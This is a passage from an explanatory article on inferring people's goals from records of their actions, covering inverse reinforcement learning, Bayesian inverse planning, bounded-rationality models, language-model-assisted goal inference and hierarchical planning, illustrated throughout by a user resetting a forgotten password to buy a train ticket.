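# Linking predictions of what people do to inferences about what they want

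## What a record of key presses shows and what it leaves out

Goal inference means working out what a person is trying to achieve from a record of their actions. Economists study a version called revealed preference, in which they infer what shoppers want from what they buy. In machine learning the usual version is inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), in which an algorithm takes in observed behaviour and returns a function that scores outcomes by how much the person wants them. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has proposed IRL as a way for AI systems to learn human values. According to the machine-learning researchers Steinhardt and Evans, IRL is attractive partly because almost any record of human behaviour is potential data. They note that Facebook's logs alone supply trillions of data points. But a system trained on such records can predict a person's next action very well without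 representing what the person wants.

Suppose Ruth is using her laptop to buy a train ticket to York. A program logs every key press and click, along with the window and page element where each occurs. She clicks the password box on the railway's site, types eleven characters and presses Enter. The site rejects them. She tries again, fails again and clicks "Forgot password?". She opens her mail, follows the link in the message, types a new password twice and saves it. Then she signs in, picks the 10:15 and pays. She did much the same last month and the month before.

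The log records all of this down to the keystroke, but not why the person did any of it, or even whether they mistyped the eleven characters or misremembered them.

### One log at four levels

Gubbi Mohanbabu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Computer Use Behavior Across Multiple Levels of Abstraction*, describe logs like Ruth's at four levels, in a scheme they call MAP (Multi-level Action Parsing). Operations are the raw inputs, such as a click or a key press. Functions and consequences describe what an input does in the interface and what changes as a result. Methods group a run of such steps into a procedure that someone performs on a particular thing in a particular kind of window. Goals name the outcome that the procedures serve. Ruth's morning would come out roughly like this:

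| Level | Failed sign-in | Reset | Purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | point, click, 12 key presses | clicks and key presses | points and clicks |
| Functions and consequences | type (text area) → text input (text area) | select (link) → open (webpage) | select (button) → confirm (form) |
| Methods | edit (password) in (website) | edit (new password) in (website) | checkout (ticket to York) in (website) |
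| Goals | Buy a train ticket | Buy a train ticket, or Reset the password | Buy a train ticket |

Fixed rules assign the operations and functions. A language model fills in the other fields, choosing from set lists for most of them and writing the goals as free text. Its only input is the trace, with no description of the task or its outcome.

Context matters even near the bottom of the scheme. Shift+H types a capital letter in a text box, but it can jump to a heading when a screen reader (software that speaks the contents of the screen aloud) is running. Labels at the top require judgement. MAP's instructions put every method under exactly one goal, so the labeller must either file the reset under buying a ticket or give it a goal of its own. A *goal* here is an outcome a person is trying to bring about, and a *subgoal* is an outcome sought as a step towards another goal. Both labels fit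 what Ruth did, because the key presses don't show whether the reset was a subgoal or an end in itself.

People have stacked descriptions in this way since at least 1983, when Stuart Card, Thomas Moran and Allen Newell published GOMS, a method for analysing how people use computers. MAP builds on the GOMS hierarchy. GOMS stands for goals, operators, methods and selection rules. *The GOMS Family of Analysis Techniques* (John and Kieras, 1994) defines operators as actions in the service of a goal, methods as sequences of operators and subgoals that accomplish it, and selection rules as rules for choosing a method when several would do. Ruth has two methods for getting into her account, typing the password from memory and resetting it. Her selection rule is to reset it after two failed attempts.

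The keystroke-level model, the simplest member of the GOMS family, keeps only the operators and adds up a standard time for each. *Using the Keystroke-Level Model to Estimate Execution Times* (Kieras, 1993) lists times for an ordinary typist. With those times, Ruth's first failed sign-in takes about 6.3 seconds: 1.2 to recall a password, 1.1 to point at the box, 0.2 to click, 0.4 to move her hand to the keyboard, and 0.28 for each of twelve keystrokes. The total is the same whatever she wants the account for.

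John and Kieras distinguish a goal from an operator in GOMS only by the level of detail that the analyst picks. "Sign in" is an operator in a coarse analysis and a goal in a finer one, and an analyst could in principle keep going down to the twitch of a muscle group. In *A Guide to GOMS Model Usability Evaluation using NGOMSL* (Kieras, 1996), the method starts only after a separate task analysis has identified what users are trying to accomplish. The designer then works down from those goals towards individual key presses. MAP works in the opposite direction and has to derive the goals from the log.

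To check the labels, Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues annotated 30 traces by hand, 2,342 actions in all, from sighted people, blind people and software agents. Agreement ranged from 77.3 per cent of actions for the interface element that an action changes to 87.3 per cent for the kind of change, and was 79.5 per cent for methods. Of 136 method errors inspected, 93.4 per cent concerned where one procedure stops and the next begins, and Ruth's morning has many such boundaries. The check did not cover goals, so the accuracy of the table's bottom row, which matters most for Ruth, has not been measured.

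The upper levels capture similarities that the raw inputs miss. The same researchers compared eight sighted and eight blind people on 30 computer tasks. The blind participants used only the keyboard, with a screen reader, while the sighted participants used both mouse and keyboard. The two groups also used the keyboard for different purposes, as 81.9 per cent of sighted users' key presses typed text, whereas 75.6 per cent of blind users' key presses moved around the interface. On a measure of similarity in recurring patterns, with a maximum of 100, the two groups scored 33 against each other at the level of operations, 73 at the level of methods and 75 at the level of goals. The score for methods was about the same as when members of each group were compared with one another (77 for sighted users, 71 for blind users).

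Some of that agreement came from the design, since everyone had the same tasks to do, and the goal labels are the ones that were not checked. In 7 of the 30 tasks, the groups were less alike in their methods than in their operations, in one case because the sighted users also stopped to check their work and close windows. Still, the finding gives a practical reason to want the higher-level description. If Ruth switched to a screen reader tomorrow, a predictor fitted to her mouse clicks would be nearly useless, even though her goal of going to York would be the same.

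### The terms of the problem

Research on inferring goals takes most of its terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns to act so as to collect reward. A *state* is the situation in which the agent acts. For Ruth, it includes the page on the screen, the contents of each box and which window is in front. Strictly, it should also include what she remembers, but the log doesn't record that. An *action* is what she does in a state, and a *low-level action* is a concrete recorded act, such as one key press. A *policy*, written π, is a rule that gives what an agent does in each state, or how likely it is to do it. For example, Ruth's policy includes clicking "Forgot password?" on the sign-in page after two failures.

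A *reward function*, written R, scores states or actions by how much the agent wants them. Ruth's would give a high score to holding a ticket to York and perhaps a small penalty to every minute at the keyboard. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, use the term *planner*, written p, for whatever turns those wants into behaviour. The planner takes a reward function and returns a policy, so that p(R) = π, and it includes all of the person's biases and limits, such as Ruth's tendency to forget passwords. The log is evidence only about π, which R and p produce together.

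To infer R from π, an observer therefore has to assume something about p. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) call this assumption about how a person's goals produce their actions a *behavioural model*. It is the observer's hypothesis about Ruth's planner, and it can differ from the planner she actually has. Skalse and Abate think that in practice it always will, because the true relation between what people want and what they do is too complicated to write down in full. A model is *misspecified* when the true process is not among those it allows for.

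The observing system's *world model* is the part that represents and predicts how the world behaves, for example, that a wrong password brings back the sign-in page and that a click on "Forgot password?" sends an email. A *latent variable* is a quantity that a model uses to explain data but that does not appear in the data. Ruth's reward function and her belief about what her password is are latent variables in any model that includes them.

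### Predicting the next key without the goal

Suppose a system predicts Ruth's next key without error. The simplest such system is a very long table that lists each state with the key or click that follows it. On the sign-in page after two failures, the entry is a click on "Forgot password?". In the reset form, it is the first character of a new password. After the sign-in, it is a click on the destination box, and then Y, O, R, K. The table is her policy, written out in full. No entry represents a desire to be in York, and adding one would not improve any prediction. The table would be equally accurate if Ruth disliked York and went because her employer sent her.

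The omission matters when the situation changes. If the railway replaces passwords with codes texted to customers, the table has no row for the page where Ruth enters the code. A system that represented the ticket as her goal could predict that she will enter the code and continue to the timetable. Armstrong and Mindermann give this kind of transfer to new environments as one reason for learning a reward function instead of copying a policy.

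Recording more key presses will not reveal what a person wants. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that an observer who knows the person's whole policy can learn nothing more by watching, because the observer can already predict everything the person will do. They also prove that many different goals fit any one policy.

Training a network only to predict can nonetheless produce something like a goal inside it. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) analyzed a neural network that other researchers had trained only to predict the next turn of a taxi in Manhattan. They found an accurate map of the streets and what they call a goal compass, an internal signal for the direction of the destination. When they steered the compass, the simulated taxi followed the new heading. When they removed it, the taxi still made legal turns but had great trouble reaching distant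 destinations. However, the network received the destination as part of its input, while Ruth's log doesn't yet include hers when she clicks "Forgot password?". York appears only later, as four more key presses.

A system that does look for a goal can find the wrong one, as in Ruth's case, which comes from an example by Steinhardt and Evans. In their example, an IRL algorithm infers a person's goals from key presses on a laptop, and the person repeatedly forgets passwords and has to reset them. Standard models of an agent with incomplete information can represent someone who lacks a fact and then learns it, but they have trouble with someone who forgets some strings of characters and remembers others. If the algorithm's behavioural model includes wants and information but not forgetting, it treats her as still knowing the password and can only conclude that she wants to reset it. Steinhardt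 and Evans warn that the algorithm might infer that the person intends to keep resetting passwords.

Such an account could predict Ruth's behaviour on the sign-in page well. But an assistant that acted on it, taking resets to be her aim, might open the reset page for her every month when she needs a password manager.

Most people who read the log would not make this mistake, because they already know from outside the log that people forget passwords and that hardly anyone resets one for its own sake. Some researchers now try to give systems this knowledge by training them to state goals directly from such records, while others build it into the behavioural model.

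To help Ruth, a system has to infer from several dozen clicks and key presses that she wants to buy a ticket to York, and that resetting her password is a step towards that goal. It also has to turn the goal into a plan that someone can carry out on this particular site, where buying a ticket requires the password Ruth has forgotten.

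## Inferring goals by working backwards from a model of planning

People often infer each other's goals from a few seconds of behaviour. If a colleague walks up to a locked office, pats both pockets and turns round, most onlookers will conclude that the colleague wants to get in and has left the key somewhere. They can do this because they assume that people mostly take sensible steps towards what they want. Inverse planning does the same reasoning by calculation. A program predicts what someone with each possible goal would probably do, then gives more weight to the goals that best fit what the person did.

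Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, formalized the idea and tested it against human judgements. They argue, in part, that people seem to reason this way from infancy. Six-month-olds treat simple hand movements as aimed at something. Between six and twelve months, babies expect even a shape on a screen to take an efficient path to its goal, and to find a new efficient path if the obstacles change.

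The method also needs little data. Many earlier programs needed the probability of each action under each goal, which somebody had to supply or estimate from a large set of recorded behaviour. An inverse planner computes these probabilities from the goal and the layout of the situation, so it can deal with situations that nobody has recorded. If Ruth's railway switched to texted codes, the planner would need only a description of the new page.

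### Bayes' rule over goals

The calculation uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence:

P(goal | actions, situation) ∝ P(actions | goal, situation) × P(goal | situation)

The last term, the *prior*, is how likely the goal seemed before the person did anything. The term before it, the *likelihood*, is how probable the observed actions would be if the person had that goal. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", and the program scales the results so that the probabilities of all the goals add to 1.

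The likelihood comes from the behavioural model. Baker and colleagues, like most researchers since, assume softmax rationality, under which people choose better actions more often but not always:

P(action | state, goal) ∝ exp(β × value of the action)

The value of an action is how well the person can expect to do after taking it, given the goal. In a maze, for example, a step that leaves a short walk to the goal has a higher value than one that leaves a long walk. The number β sets how reliably the person picks the best action. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they get closer to always picking the best action.

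Suppose an observer has Ruth's logs for three months and wants to know whether she needs to be in York by noon (goal A) or at any time that day (goal B). Each month she chooses between a morning and an afternoon train at the same price. Under goal A the morning train is worth 1 and the afternoon train 0, while under goal B the two are worth the same. The observer gives each goal a probability of 0.50 and sets β to 2.

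Under goal A, the probability that Ruth picks the morning train is e² / (e² + e⁰), or 7.39 / 8.39, which is 0.88. Under goal B it is 0.50. After she takes one morning train, the observer's belief in goal A is

(0.50 × 0.88) / (0.50 × 0.88 + 0.50 × 0.50) = 0.64.

A second morning train raises it to 0.76 and a third to 0.85. Each choice is weak evidence by itself, but the evidence accumulates as long as her goal stays the same.

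The setting of β matters most when someone acts out of character. If Ruth had taken an afternoon train in the first month, the observer's belief in goal A would have fallen from 0.50 to 0.19. With β = 5, it would have fallen to 0.01, because that observer expects almost no slips. Three morning trains raise the belief to 0.89 with β = 5, only slightly more than the 0.85 reached with the lower setting.

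### The maze experiments

To find out whether people reason like this, Baker and colleagues showed 16 volunteers animations of a dot moving through a grid of squares. They told the volunteers that each dot was an intelligent alien heading for one of three marked goals. Each animation paused partway, and the volunteers rated how likely each goal was. Across the 99 displays, the goals were in different places, and a wall in the middle was either solid or had a gap.

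When the alien went round a solid wall, people thought goals A and B were about equally likely. But when it took the same path round a wall with a gap, they thought goal B was less likely, because an alien heading there would have gone straight through the gap.

In a second experiment, 16 volunteers saw a longer path and judged what the alien had been aiming for at an earlier moment. In a third, 23 volunteers watched up to four complete journeys by the same alien and predicted which of two routes it would take from a new starting point. The researchers compared the answers with three inverse-planning models and with a simple rule, that the goal is whatever the dot last moved towards. This table gives the correlation of each with people's answers, where 1 is a perfect match:

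| Model | Current goal | Earlier goal | Next route |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| A goal that can change on the way | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| A final goal with a possible subgoal | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Direction of the last step | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The best models fit very well, but the researchers tuned each model's settings separately for each experiment, and no one model was best in all of them. The simple rule came close to the best model in the first two experiments. Most of the rule's errors there came when the last step was ambiguous but the whole path was not.

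The simple rule failed badly only in the third experiment, which has the most bearing on Ruth. People inferred a subgoal when the alien made a detour through the same square from several starting points, and they were surer when the detour was longer. Baker and colleagues compare this to someone who regularly goes a few blocks out of their way on the walk home, presumably to buy groceries. But people did not infer a subgoal when a wall explained the bend in the path.

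Ruth's log shows a detour through the password reset page every month. An observer who knows that she has forgotten her password can see that she can't log in directly and that the reset is the shortest way to get in. An observer who doesn't know this would take the reset page for one of her goals, like the grocery shop.

These correlations measure agreement with human observers. The researchers drew the paths themselves, so the experiments could not show how often the method recovers a real person's goal.

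### People who plan only a few steps ahead

The softmax model computes the best route from every position and then adds random errors. People make a different kind of mistake when they don't think far enough ahead, but observers are surprisingly good at inferring their goals anyway. *Building machines that better understand human goals*, an article from MIT's AI laboratory, CSAIL, describes a well-known experiment by Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello. A man carrying a stack of books bangs them against the closed doors of a cabinet. An 18-month-old watching him can tell what he wants despite his failure, and walks over to open the doors.

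Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, built a method that can make inferences of this kind. *Boundedly rational* means sensible within limits, and here the limit is on how much planning someone does before acting. Their model of a person works like this:

1. The person has a goal and draws a search budget at random. The budget is the number of situations they will consider before they stop thinking, and very long searches are rare.
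2. They search forward from where they are. They usually explore the most promising option next, judging it by the cost so far plus a rough guess at the distance left, but sometimes they pick a worse one.
3. When the budget runs out, they settle on a partial plan that leads to the last situation they considered.
4. They carry out the partial plan and then plan again from wherever they have got to. If something unexpected happens, they replan sooner.

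The observer runs this model many times, each with a different guess at the goal and the partial plan. When the real person moves, the observer gives more weight to the guesses that predicted the move and less to the rest. From time to time it drops the weak guesses and copies the strong ones. It also tries goals near the person's current position, in case it has discarded the right one too early, and it can redo a plan from the point where the person departed from it. This method, called Sequential Inverse Plan Search (SIPS), saves a great deal of computing because the observer extends a plan only when the person has reached the end of it, so it never has to solve the whole problem for every goal.

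One of their test problems is a maze with coloured gems behind locked doors, in which each key opens one door and is then used up. In one run, the agent wants the blue gem and has a single key. It should collect two more keys first, but it opens the first door on the way to the gem and gets stuck. An observer who assumes full planning would find this strange for an agent that wants the blue gem, because it puts the gem permanently out of reach. But an agent that looks only a few steps ahead might well do it, because it brings the agent closer to the gem. SIPS therefore infers that the blue gem is the goal when the door opens, even though the agent will never get it.

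In a pilot study, eight people judged ten journeys through these mazes, including six with poor or failed plans. Their judgements correlated at 0.89 with those of SIPS and at 0.51 with those of a softmax baseline. The sample was small, but the difference is large. The baseline tended to attribute backtracking to random error, so it kept favouring its first guess even after the agent had plainly turned back for something else.

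SIPS was also much faster. In the gem mazes it took about 0.9 seconds per step, while an ordinary softmax method took 154 seconds. Three-quarters of the way through a journey, SIPS ranked the true goal first in 74 per cent of cases. The ordinary method did so in 33 per cent, the same as guessing among three gems. This comparison somewhat favours SIPS, because the ordinary method ran out of time before finishing its calculation. A version of the ordinary method that was given the routes beforehand scored 80 per cent. The ordinary method also did better than SIPS on a small taxi problem where it could finish, scoring 92 per cent against 67.

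The more important test used journeys by five people, whose planning nobody had programmed. SIPS ranked the right goal first in 79 per cent of cases in the gem mazes and 73 per cent in a block-stacking game.

### Mistaken goals, plans and actions

In *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents*, Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021) extended the SIPS model beyond poor planning to cover two more kinds of mistake. First, a person can confuse the goal with something similar, for example by stacking lettered blocks to spell "paer" when they mean "pear". At each step there is a small chance that a scrambled goal replaces the real one, and a small chance that the person notices and switches back. Second, the person can slip and do something other than the next step of their plan. The observer has to infer the original goal from actions that may contain any of the three kinds of mistake.

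The "paer" case shows why it helps to distinguish between kinds of mistakes. As soon as all four letters were in the tower, people watching concluded that the goal was "pear", and the extended model produced the same result. A plain softmax model rated "reap" as more likely, which takes fewer moves to reach from "paer".

Over 16 block-stacking sequences, the extended model's inferences correlated at 0.86 with the judgements of 27 people. In the gem mazes, where goals are too simple to confuse, a version that modelled only planning mistakes and slips correlated at 0.87 with the judgements of 18 people. The softmax model did as well or slightly better in some places. It handled slips well in the gem mazes and planning mistakes well in the block game, probably because those planning mistakes took only a move or two to undo. The extended model's additions are most useful when a mistake is too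 large to be explained as a slip.

Many observers got the goal right without being able to say what had gone wrong. When Alanqary and colleagues asked people whether they had just seen a mistake, 81 per cent spotted one in the gem mazes and 70 per cent in the block game. But they identified slips as slips only 20 per cent of the time.

This model comes close to describing Ruth. If she types her old password with two characters swapped, she is making the same kind of mistake the block-stacker made with "paer". However, the model assumes that the person and the observer have the same beliefs about the world, so it can't represent someone who is sure of a wrong password. Other inverse-planning models include false beliefs, and some also treat a person as several planners working at different levels.

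### When simple cues are enough

Full inverse planning takes a lot of computation, and the maze results suggest that a rule needing much less often gives the same answer. In *Modeling human intention inference in continuous 3D domains*, Qian, Kryven and colleagues (2021) studied when the two agree, using people reaching for objects on a table. They recorded two actors picking up one of 18 objects, sometimes with a transparent barrier in the way. Volunteers watched part of each reach, as video or as an animated stick figure, and guessed which object the actor was reaching for.

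The inverse-planning model simulates the actor's body, including its joint limits, and plans a low-effort reach to every object. It then compares the simulated wrist movements with the real one. The researchers compared the model with three shortcuts: picking the object nearest the wrist, extending the wrist's path in a straight line, and extending it along a curve.

Early in a reach, the body simulation matched people's guesses slightly better than the shortcuts did, especially when the barrier was present. In one example, both people and the simulation identified the object as soon as the arm began to lift over the barrier, while the curve identified it only after the wrist had passed its highest point. Late in the reach, the shortcuts matched people's guesses as well as the simulation did, or better.

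The same would be true of Ruth. Once she has typed "York" into the destination box, we can tell where she is going without a planner. But the shortcut fails while she is on the password reset page, when an assistant could help her most, because extending her current path leads only to a new password.

A log like Ruth's also contains pauses, and an observer may know which goals are achievable. In *Human Goal Recognition as Bayesian Inference*, Zhang, Kemp and Lipovetzky (2024) tested how much weight people give to these two cues. They used Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes to target squares, and analysed answers from 95 people. Each puzzle had two possible targets, one of which was sometimes impossible to reach. Participants first solved puzzles themselves and then guessed which target another player was aiming for.

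People's judgements about the player's goal depended most on the player's actions. Before seeing any actions, people slightly favoured a target that could be reached, giving it an average rating of 0.56 in one set of puzzles. That rating rose to 0.81 if the player then moved towards it and fell to 0.24 if the player moved towards the impossible target. People were therefore quite willing to conclude that someone was trying to do something impossible.

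Pauses had a smaller effect. When one target was easy and the other hard, people's confidence in the easy one was 0.86 after a quick move and 0.75 after a long pause. In puzzles where a pause might mean the player was choosing between two paths, pausing made almost no difference. The preference for reachable targets looked more like a preference for easy ones, and a formula based only on each target's difficulty correlated at 0.91 with people's first guesses.

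The model that best matched people overall combined this preference for easy goals with a planner that looks only a limited way ahead, and it ignored pauses. A model that assumed complete plans did much worse. Zhang and colleagues' participants, like those in the gem mazes, seem to expect other people to plan as they go.

### Where the list of goals comes from

In nearly all of this work, somebody gives the program a list of possible goals. The 2020 experiments used lists of three to twenty goals, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues named this as an important limitation, since the goals people pursue are endless. The limitation is serious because Bayes' rule only divides belief among the goals on the list. If the list for Ruth's observer includes "reset the password" and "update the account" but not "buy a ticket to York", belief in the ticket stays at zero whatever she does, and the observer may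 become very confident in a wrong answer.

A longer list helps, but the program has to plan for every goal on it. People apparently avoid this by thinking of a few plausible goals and checking them. Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples*, built a model that does the same and tested it on the block-stacking game. This time the target could be any English word of three to eight letters that the blocks could spell, which left 145 to 807 possibilities.

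The model suggests words that would complete the towers so far, using simple statistics about letter sequences. Inverse planning then removes the suggestions that don't fit the person's actions. Suppose someone puts an "i" on top of "nk", and the model suggests "pink". Next they put a "t" on top of the "p". The letters for "pink" are all still there, but a person spelling it would have moved the "p" onto "ink", so the model drops the word and tries others.

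The researchers recruited 100 people and compared their guesses with the model's on a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical). The best version of the model kept only two guesses at a time and scored 0.35. A version that planned for every possible word scored 0.31, and versions that suggested words without checking them scored 0.30 to 0.32. When the researchers compared two groups of people with each other, the score was 0.44. The differences between the models are modest, but checking clearly helped in the puzzles designed to make the obvious word wrong. The result suggests that an observer doesn't need to consider every possible word if it has a good source of suggestions.

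Outside word games, a large language model is the obvious source of hypotheses about people's goals, because its training text covers most of the things people try to do. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham, 2025) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to write 20 hypotheses about a diner's tastes. The diner starts within sight of an open Chinese restaurant, walks on until finding that the Japanese restaurant is closed, then goes back and eats Chinese food. The best explanation is that the diner likes Japanese food most and Chinese food second.

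When the researchers asked GPT-4o directly, it gave that hypothesis a probability of 1.2 per cent. They then had it estimate how likely each move would be under each hypothesis and combined the estimates with Bayes' rule, which raised the probability to 48.4 per cent. Two other prompting methods instead raised the probability that the diner preferred Chinese food, which is where the last few steps led.

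In that system, the language model both suggests the hypotheses and estimates the likelihoods. *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2025) presents LIRAS, which uses a planner to estimate the likelihoods instead. A language model reads the description of a scene and writes out the rules of that world and the goals and beliefs that someone in it might have. A program descended from SIPS then does the planning and the Bayesian calculation.

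On two standard psychology tasks, LIRAS's inferences had correlations of 0.75 to 0.87 with human judgements. When the same language model wrote the same descriptions but answered the questions itself, the correlations were between −0.08 and 0.20. This is strong evidence that the planner substantially improved the inferences, but weaker evidence that every language model needs one. OpenAI's o3, a much stronger model, did about as well as LIRAS on most versions of the gem maze without a planner, and fell clearly behind only when a rule change let keys open more than one door. LIRAS also needs to be given the possible actions, and it works only in environments where space is divided into squares and time into steps.

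Gusmão, Oren and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models*, tested newer models on choosing the right goal from a list in four planning problems. They compared the models with a symbolic method, which works out the actions each goal requires and counts how many the person has taken. When every action was visible, the symbolic method included the true goal among its top choices 98.8 per cent of the time, compared with 78.5 per cent for GPT-5.4 and 96.9 per cent for GPT-OSS-20B, a small model that anyone can download. GPT-4o scored about 44 per cent whether it was shown a tenth of the actions or all of them, so it was evidently relying on what such agents usually want and making almost no use of what this one did. Some language models can therefore use a long series of actions to infer a goal, but good general knowledge of goals doesn't guarantee this ability,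 so an explicit calculation is a useful safeguard.

More recent systems divide the work differently. *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026) describes a robot that helps a person build something without knowing which design they have in mind. A language model predicts what the person would do under each candidate design and compares the predictions with what they did. The system follows the logic of inverse planning without computing a best plan for each design. *Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2024) uses a language model to add and remove candidate goals during a conversation, and *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) infers goals from both speech and actions. Other researchers replace the planner with a network trained to predict goals directly.

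These systems make the list of goals much less of a problem, but they introduce new errors. *AutoToM* (2025) describes another system that pairs a language model with Bayesian inverse planning, and reports that the system sometimes suggests irrelevant hypotheses and misjudges likelihoods when several hypotheses are similar. The goals "buy a ticket" and "buy a ticket and change the password" are similar in this way.

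A language model could easily suggest the goal "buy a train ticket" from a log that opens on a railway's website. Whether that goal is kept depends on the planner used to test it. If the planner leaves out forgetting, each reset will still count as evidence against the goal.

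## Modelling people as planners at several levels

To get to York, Ruth decides to buy a ticket, then to fill in the destination box, and then types "York" without working out how pressing Y will help her get there. A single-level inverse planner scores every key press directly by its value for the final goal. Some researchers instead assume a chain of plans, in which a step in one plan becomes the goal of a more detailed plan below it.

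Charlie Steiner's AI safety blog post *Hierarchical planning* explains the idea with a trip to buy groceries. The shopper plans to cycle to the supermarket, get some vegetables and tofu, and come home. This plan doesn't specify muscle contractions or what to do if the peanut butter is on the second shelf instead of the third. To start on it, the shopper makes a smaller plan to put on shoes and a coat and fetch the bike. Putting on shoes requires a still smaller plan, and only the lowest level contains commands to particular muscles.

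### Context agents

Steiner turns this picture into a model called a context agent. A *context* is a small decision problem with its own states, actions and probabilities that each action leads to each state. It also has a rule for working out the current state from everything the agent has done and seen. The reward function comes from outside the context, so the agent can use the same context for many goals. For example, the context for riding a bike is the same whether the rider wants to reach the supermarket or a friend's house.

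Actions do two jobs. In the context where the agent chooses it, "go to the shop" is a step that probably changes the state from "at home" to "at the shop". Choosing it also selects a new context and a reward for that context:

T(c, a) = (c′, R′)

Here c is the current context, a is the action, c′ is the new context and R′ is the new reward. In the new context, the goal is to be at the shop, and the actions are steps such as putting on shoes.

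The agent alternates between planning and acting:

1. It begins in a fixed starting context with a fixed reward.
2. It looks for the policy that earns the most reward there and picks that policy's first action.
3. If the action is an abstract one, T supplies a new context and reward, and the agent goes back to step 2.
4. If the action is a real one, such as a muscle command, the agent carries it out, records what it observes and returns to the starting context.

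Ruth's chain might run from going to York down to buying a ticket, signing in, typing the password and pressing one key. She would then plan the whole chain again before pressing the next key. People don't have time to do this, and Steiner says that context agents in this form are impractical, though there are ways to reduce the computation they need.

A context can lead back to an earlier one, so the contexts don't have to form a strict hierarchy. Suppose the light on the shopper's bike dies on the way. The plan to go to the shop led to the context for riding a bike, where the best action is now to buy batteries. That leads back to going to the shop, but with a different reward. Ruth could get into a similar loop. If her mail account had signed her out, signing in to the railway's site would lead to the reset, the reset would lead to her mail, and her mail would lead to another sign-in page.

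A loop like this is harmless as long as the agent eventually acts, so Steiner requires it to reach a real action with probability 1. This is easy to ensure when the moves between contexts are partly random. An agent that always makes the same plan and the same moves could loop forever, but a little added randomness helps it escape.

### Strict hierarchies and options

Steiner contrasts context agents with stricter models, in which planning only moves from the general to the specific. The hierarchical task network, a widely used model of this type, lists abstract tasks and the methods for breaking each one into smaller tasks, down to single actions. An observer can use it to work backwards from a person's actions to the task that would break down into them.

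This works badly when a person does something that the network's designer left out. Zhang, Ip and colleagues (2026) showed this in *A Probabilistic Framework for Hierarchical Goal Recognition*, using an earlier program that accepts a goal only if the goal accounts for every observed action. The program correctly recognised that a cook was making spaghetti carbonara. When the researchers inserted one stray action, adding milk to a second pan, the program inferred that the cook was also making vanilla pudding. When the stray action was adding spaghetti to a third pan, the program found no explanation. Ruth's log would cause the same problem if a network for buying tickets had no method that included a reset.

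Zhang, Ip and colleagues replace the yes-or-no test with probabilities. For each goal, they compare the best plan that includes the observed actions with the best plan overall, and they favour goals for which the first is nearly as good as the second. In a simulated kitchen with over 1,000 possible menus, their method's first guess was right 44.0 per cent of the time after 40 per cent of the actions, against 32.6 per cent for the older program. After 80 per cent of the actions, the older program was right more often, at 91.5 per cent against 80.3, probably because the simulated cooks always followed the best plan, as that program assumes. In theory the new method also tolerates stray actions, but the researchers could not test this properly because they had no planner that could add such actions to a plan.

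Another way to represent the levels is with *options*, which are reusable actions with many steps. According to *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of hierarchical reinforcement learning, an option has three parts: a function for where it can start, a policy, and a function for when it stops. "Reset the password" could be one of Ruth's options. It can start on any page with a "Forgot password?" link, its policy is the usual series of clicks and key presses, and it stops when the site accepts the new password.

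An option already includes a policy, whereas an abstract action in a context agent sets a new problem to solve. If Ruth's reset is an option, she will do it in much the same way every month. If she is a context agent, she will work out the steps each time and could stop at any key press, for example if she remembered the old password. Options seem better for describing habits, and contexts for describing unfamiliar tasks.

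### Inferring wants from routines

People often fall back on a routine that has worked before without checking for something better. Cundy and Filan (2018), in *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of someone who crosses a city by taxi because they consider only taxis and walking. Borrowing a friend's bicycle might be faster, but it doesn't occur to them. An algorithm that assumes they considered every option might conclude that they like sitting in taxis.

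Cundy and Filan's algorithm assumes that a person makes softmax choices among options, with ordinary actions counted as options of one step. The observer sees the actions but not the options, so the algorithm lists every sequence of options that could have produced them and adds up the probabilities:

P(actions | reward) = Σ P(actions | option sequence) × P(option sequence | reward)

This can greatly change the conclusion. Suppose the railway's site has a guest checkout that Ruth has never noticed, so she could buy a ticket without resetting her password. The reset takes ten steps, and each step is half as likely if she wants a ticket as if she wants a new password. A single-level observer multiplies the ten ratios together and gets odds of 1,024 to 1 that she wants a new password. An observer who treats the reset as one decision counts the ratio once and gets odds of 2 to 1.

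The researchers first tested the algorithm on a simulated taxi driver in a grid of 25 squares. The driver collects a passenger from one of four landmarks and delivers them to another. Every move carries a penalty, except moves into certain squares, at most five, which represent streets the driver enjoys. The algorithm had to infer which squares carried no penalty, from about 6.7 million possibilities. The driver's routines led to squares next to the landmarks rather than the landmarks themselves, much as someone might know the way to the office and find a nearby shop from there.

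When the algorithm was given these routines, it kept assigning a high probability to the right answer as the number of journeys rose to five. Under standard Bayesian IRL, the probability of the right answer fell with each journey. In a harder version, the algorithm was given only the fact that the driver had at most three routines, each leading to one of 16 squares. It assigned the right answer a probability of 0.55, while the standard method assigned it less than 0.03.

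The second test used real people playing Wikispeedia, a game in which players try to get from one Wikipedia article to another by clicking links. Given a player's first few clicks, the algorithm had to choose between the player's target and a random page the same distance away, so guessing would be right half the time. Adding routines for reaching popular pages, such as "United States" and "Europe", raised the average accuracy from 62 to 66 per cent. That matched an earlier method based on the similarity of the articles' text, but was less accurate than one that used hand-designed features.

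The gain is modest, and the test left out every game in which a player used the back button, and with them many of the wrong turns that players noticed. The best-fitting model had about 150 routines. Cundy and Filan's method could not have inferred that many from the clicks, because there are far too many possible sets to search. They supplied the routines themselves, using the pages that players visited most.

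### Later methods

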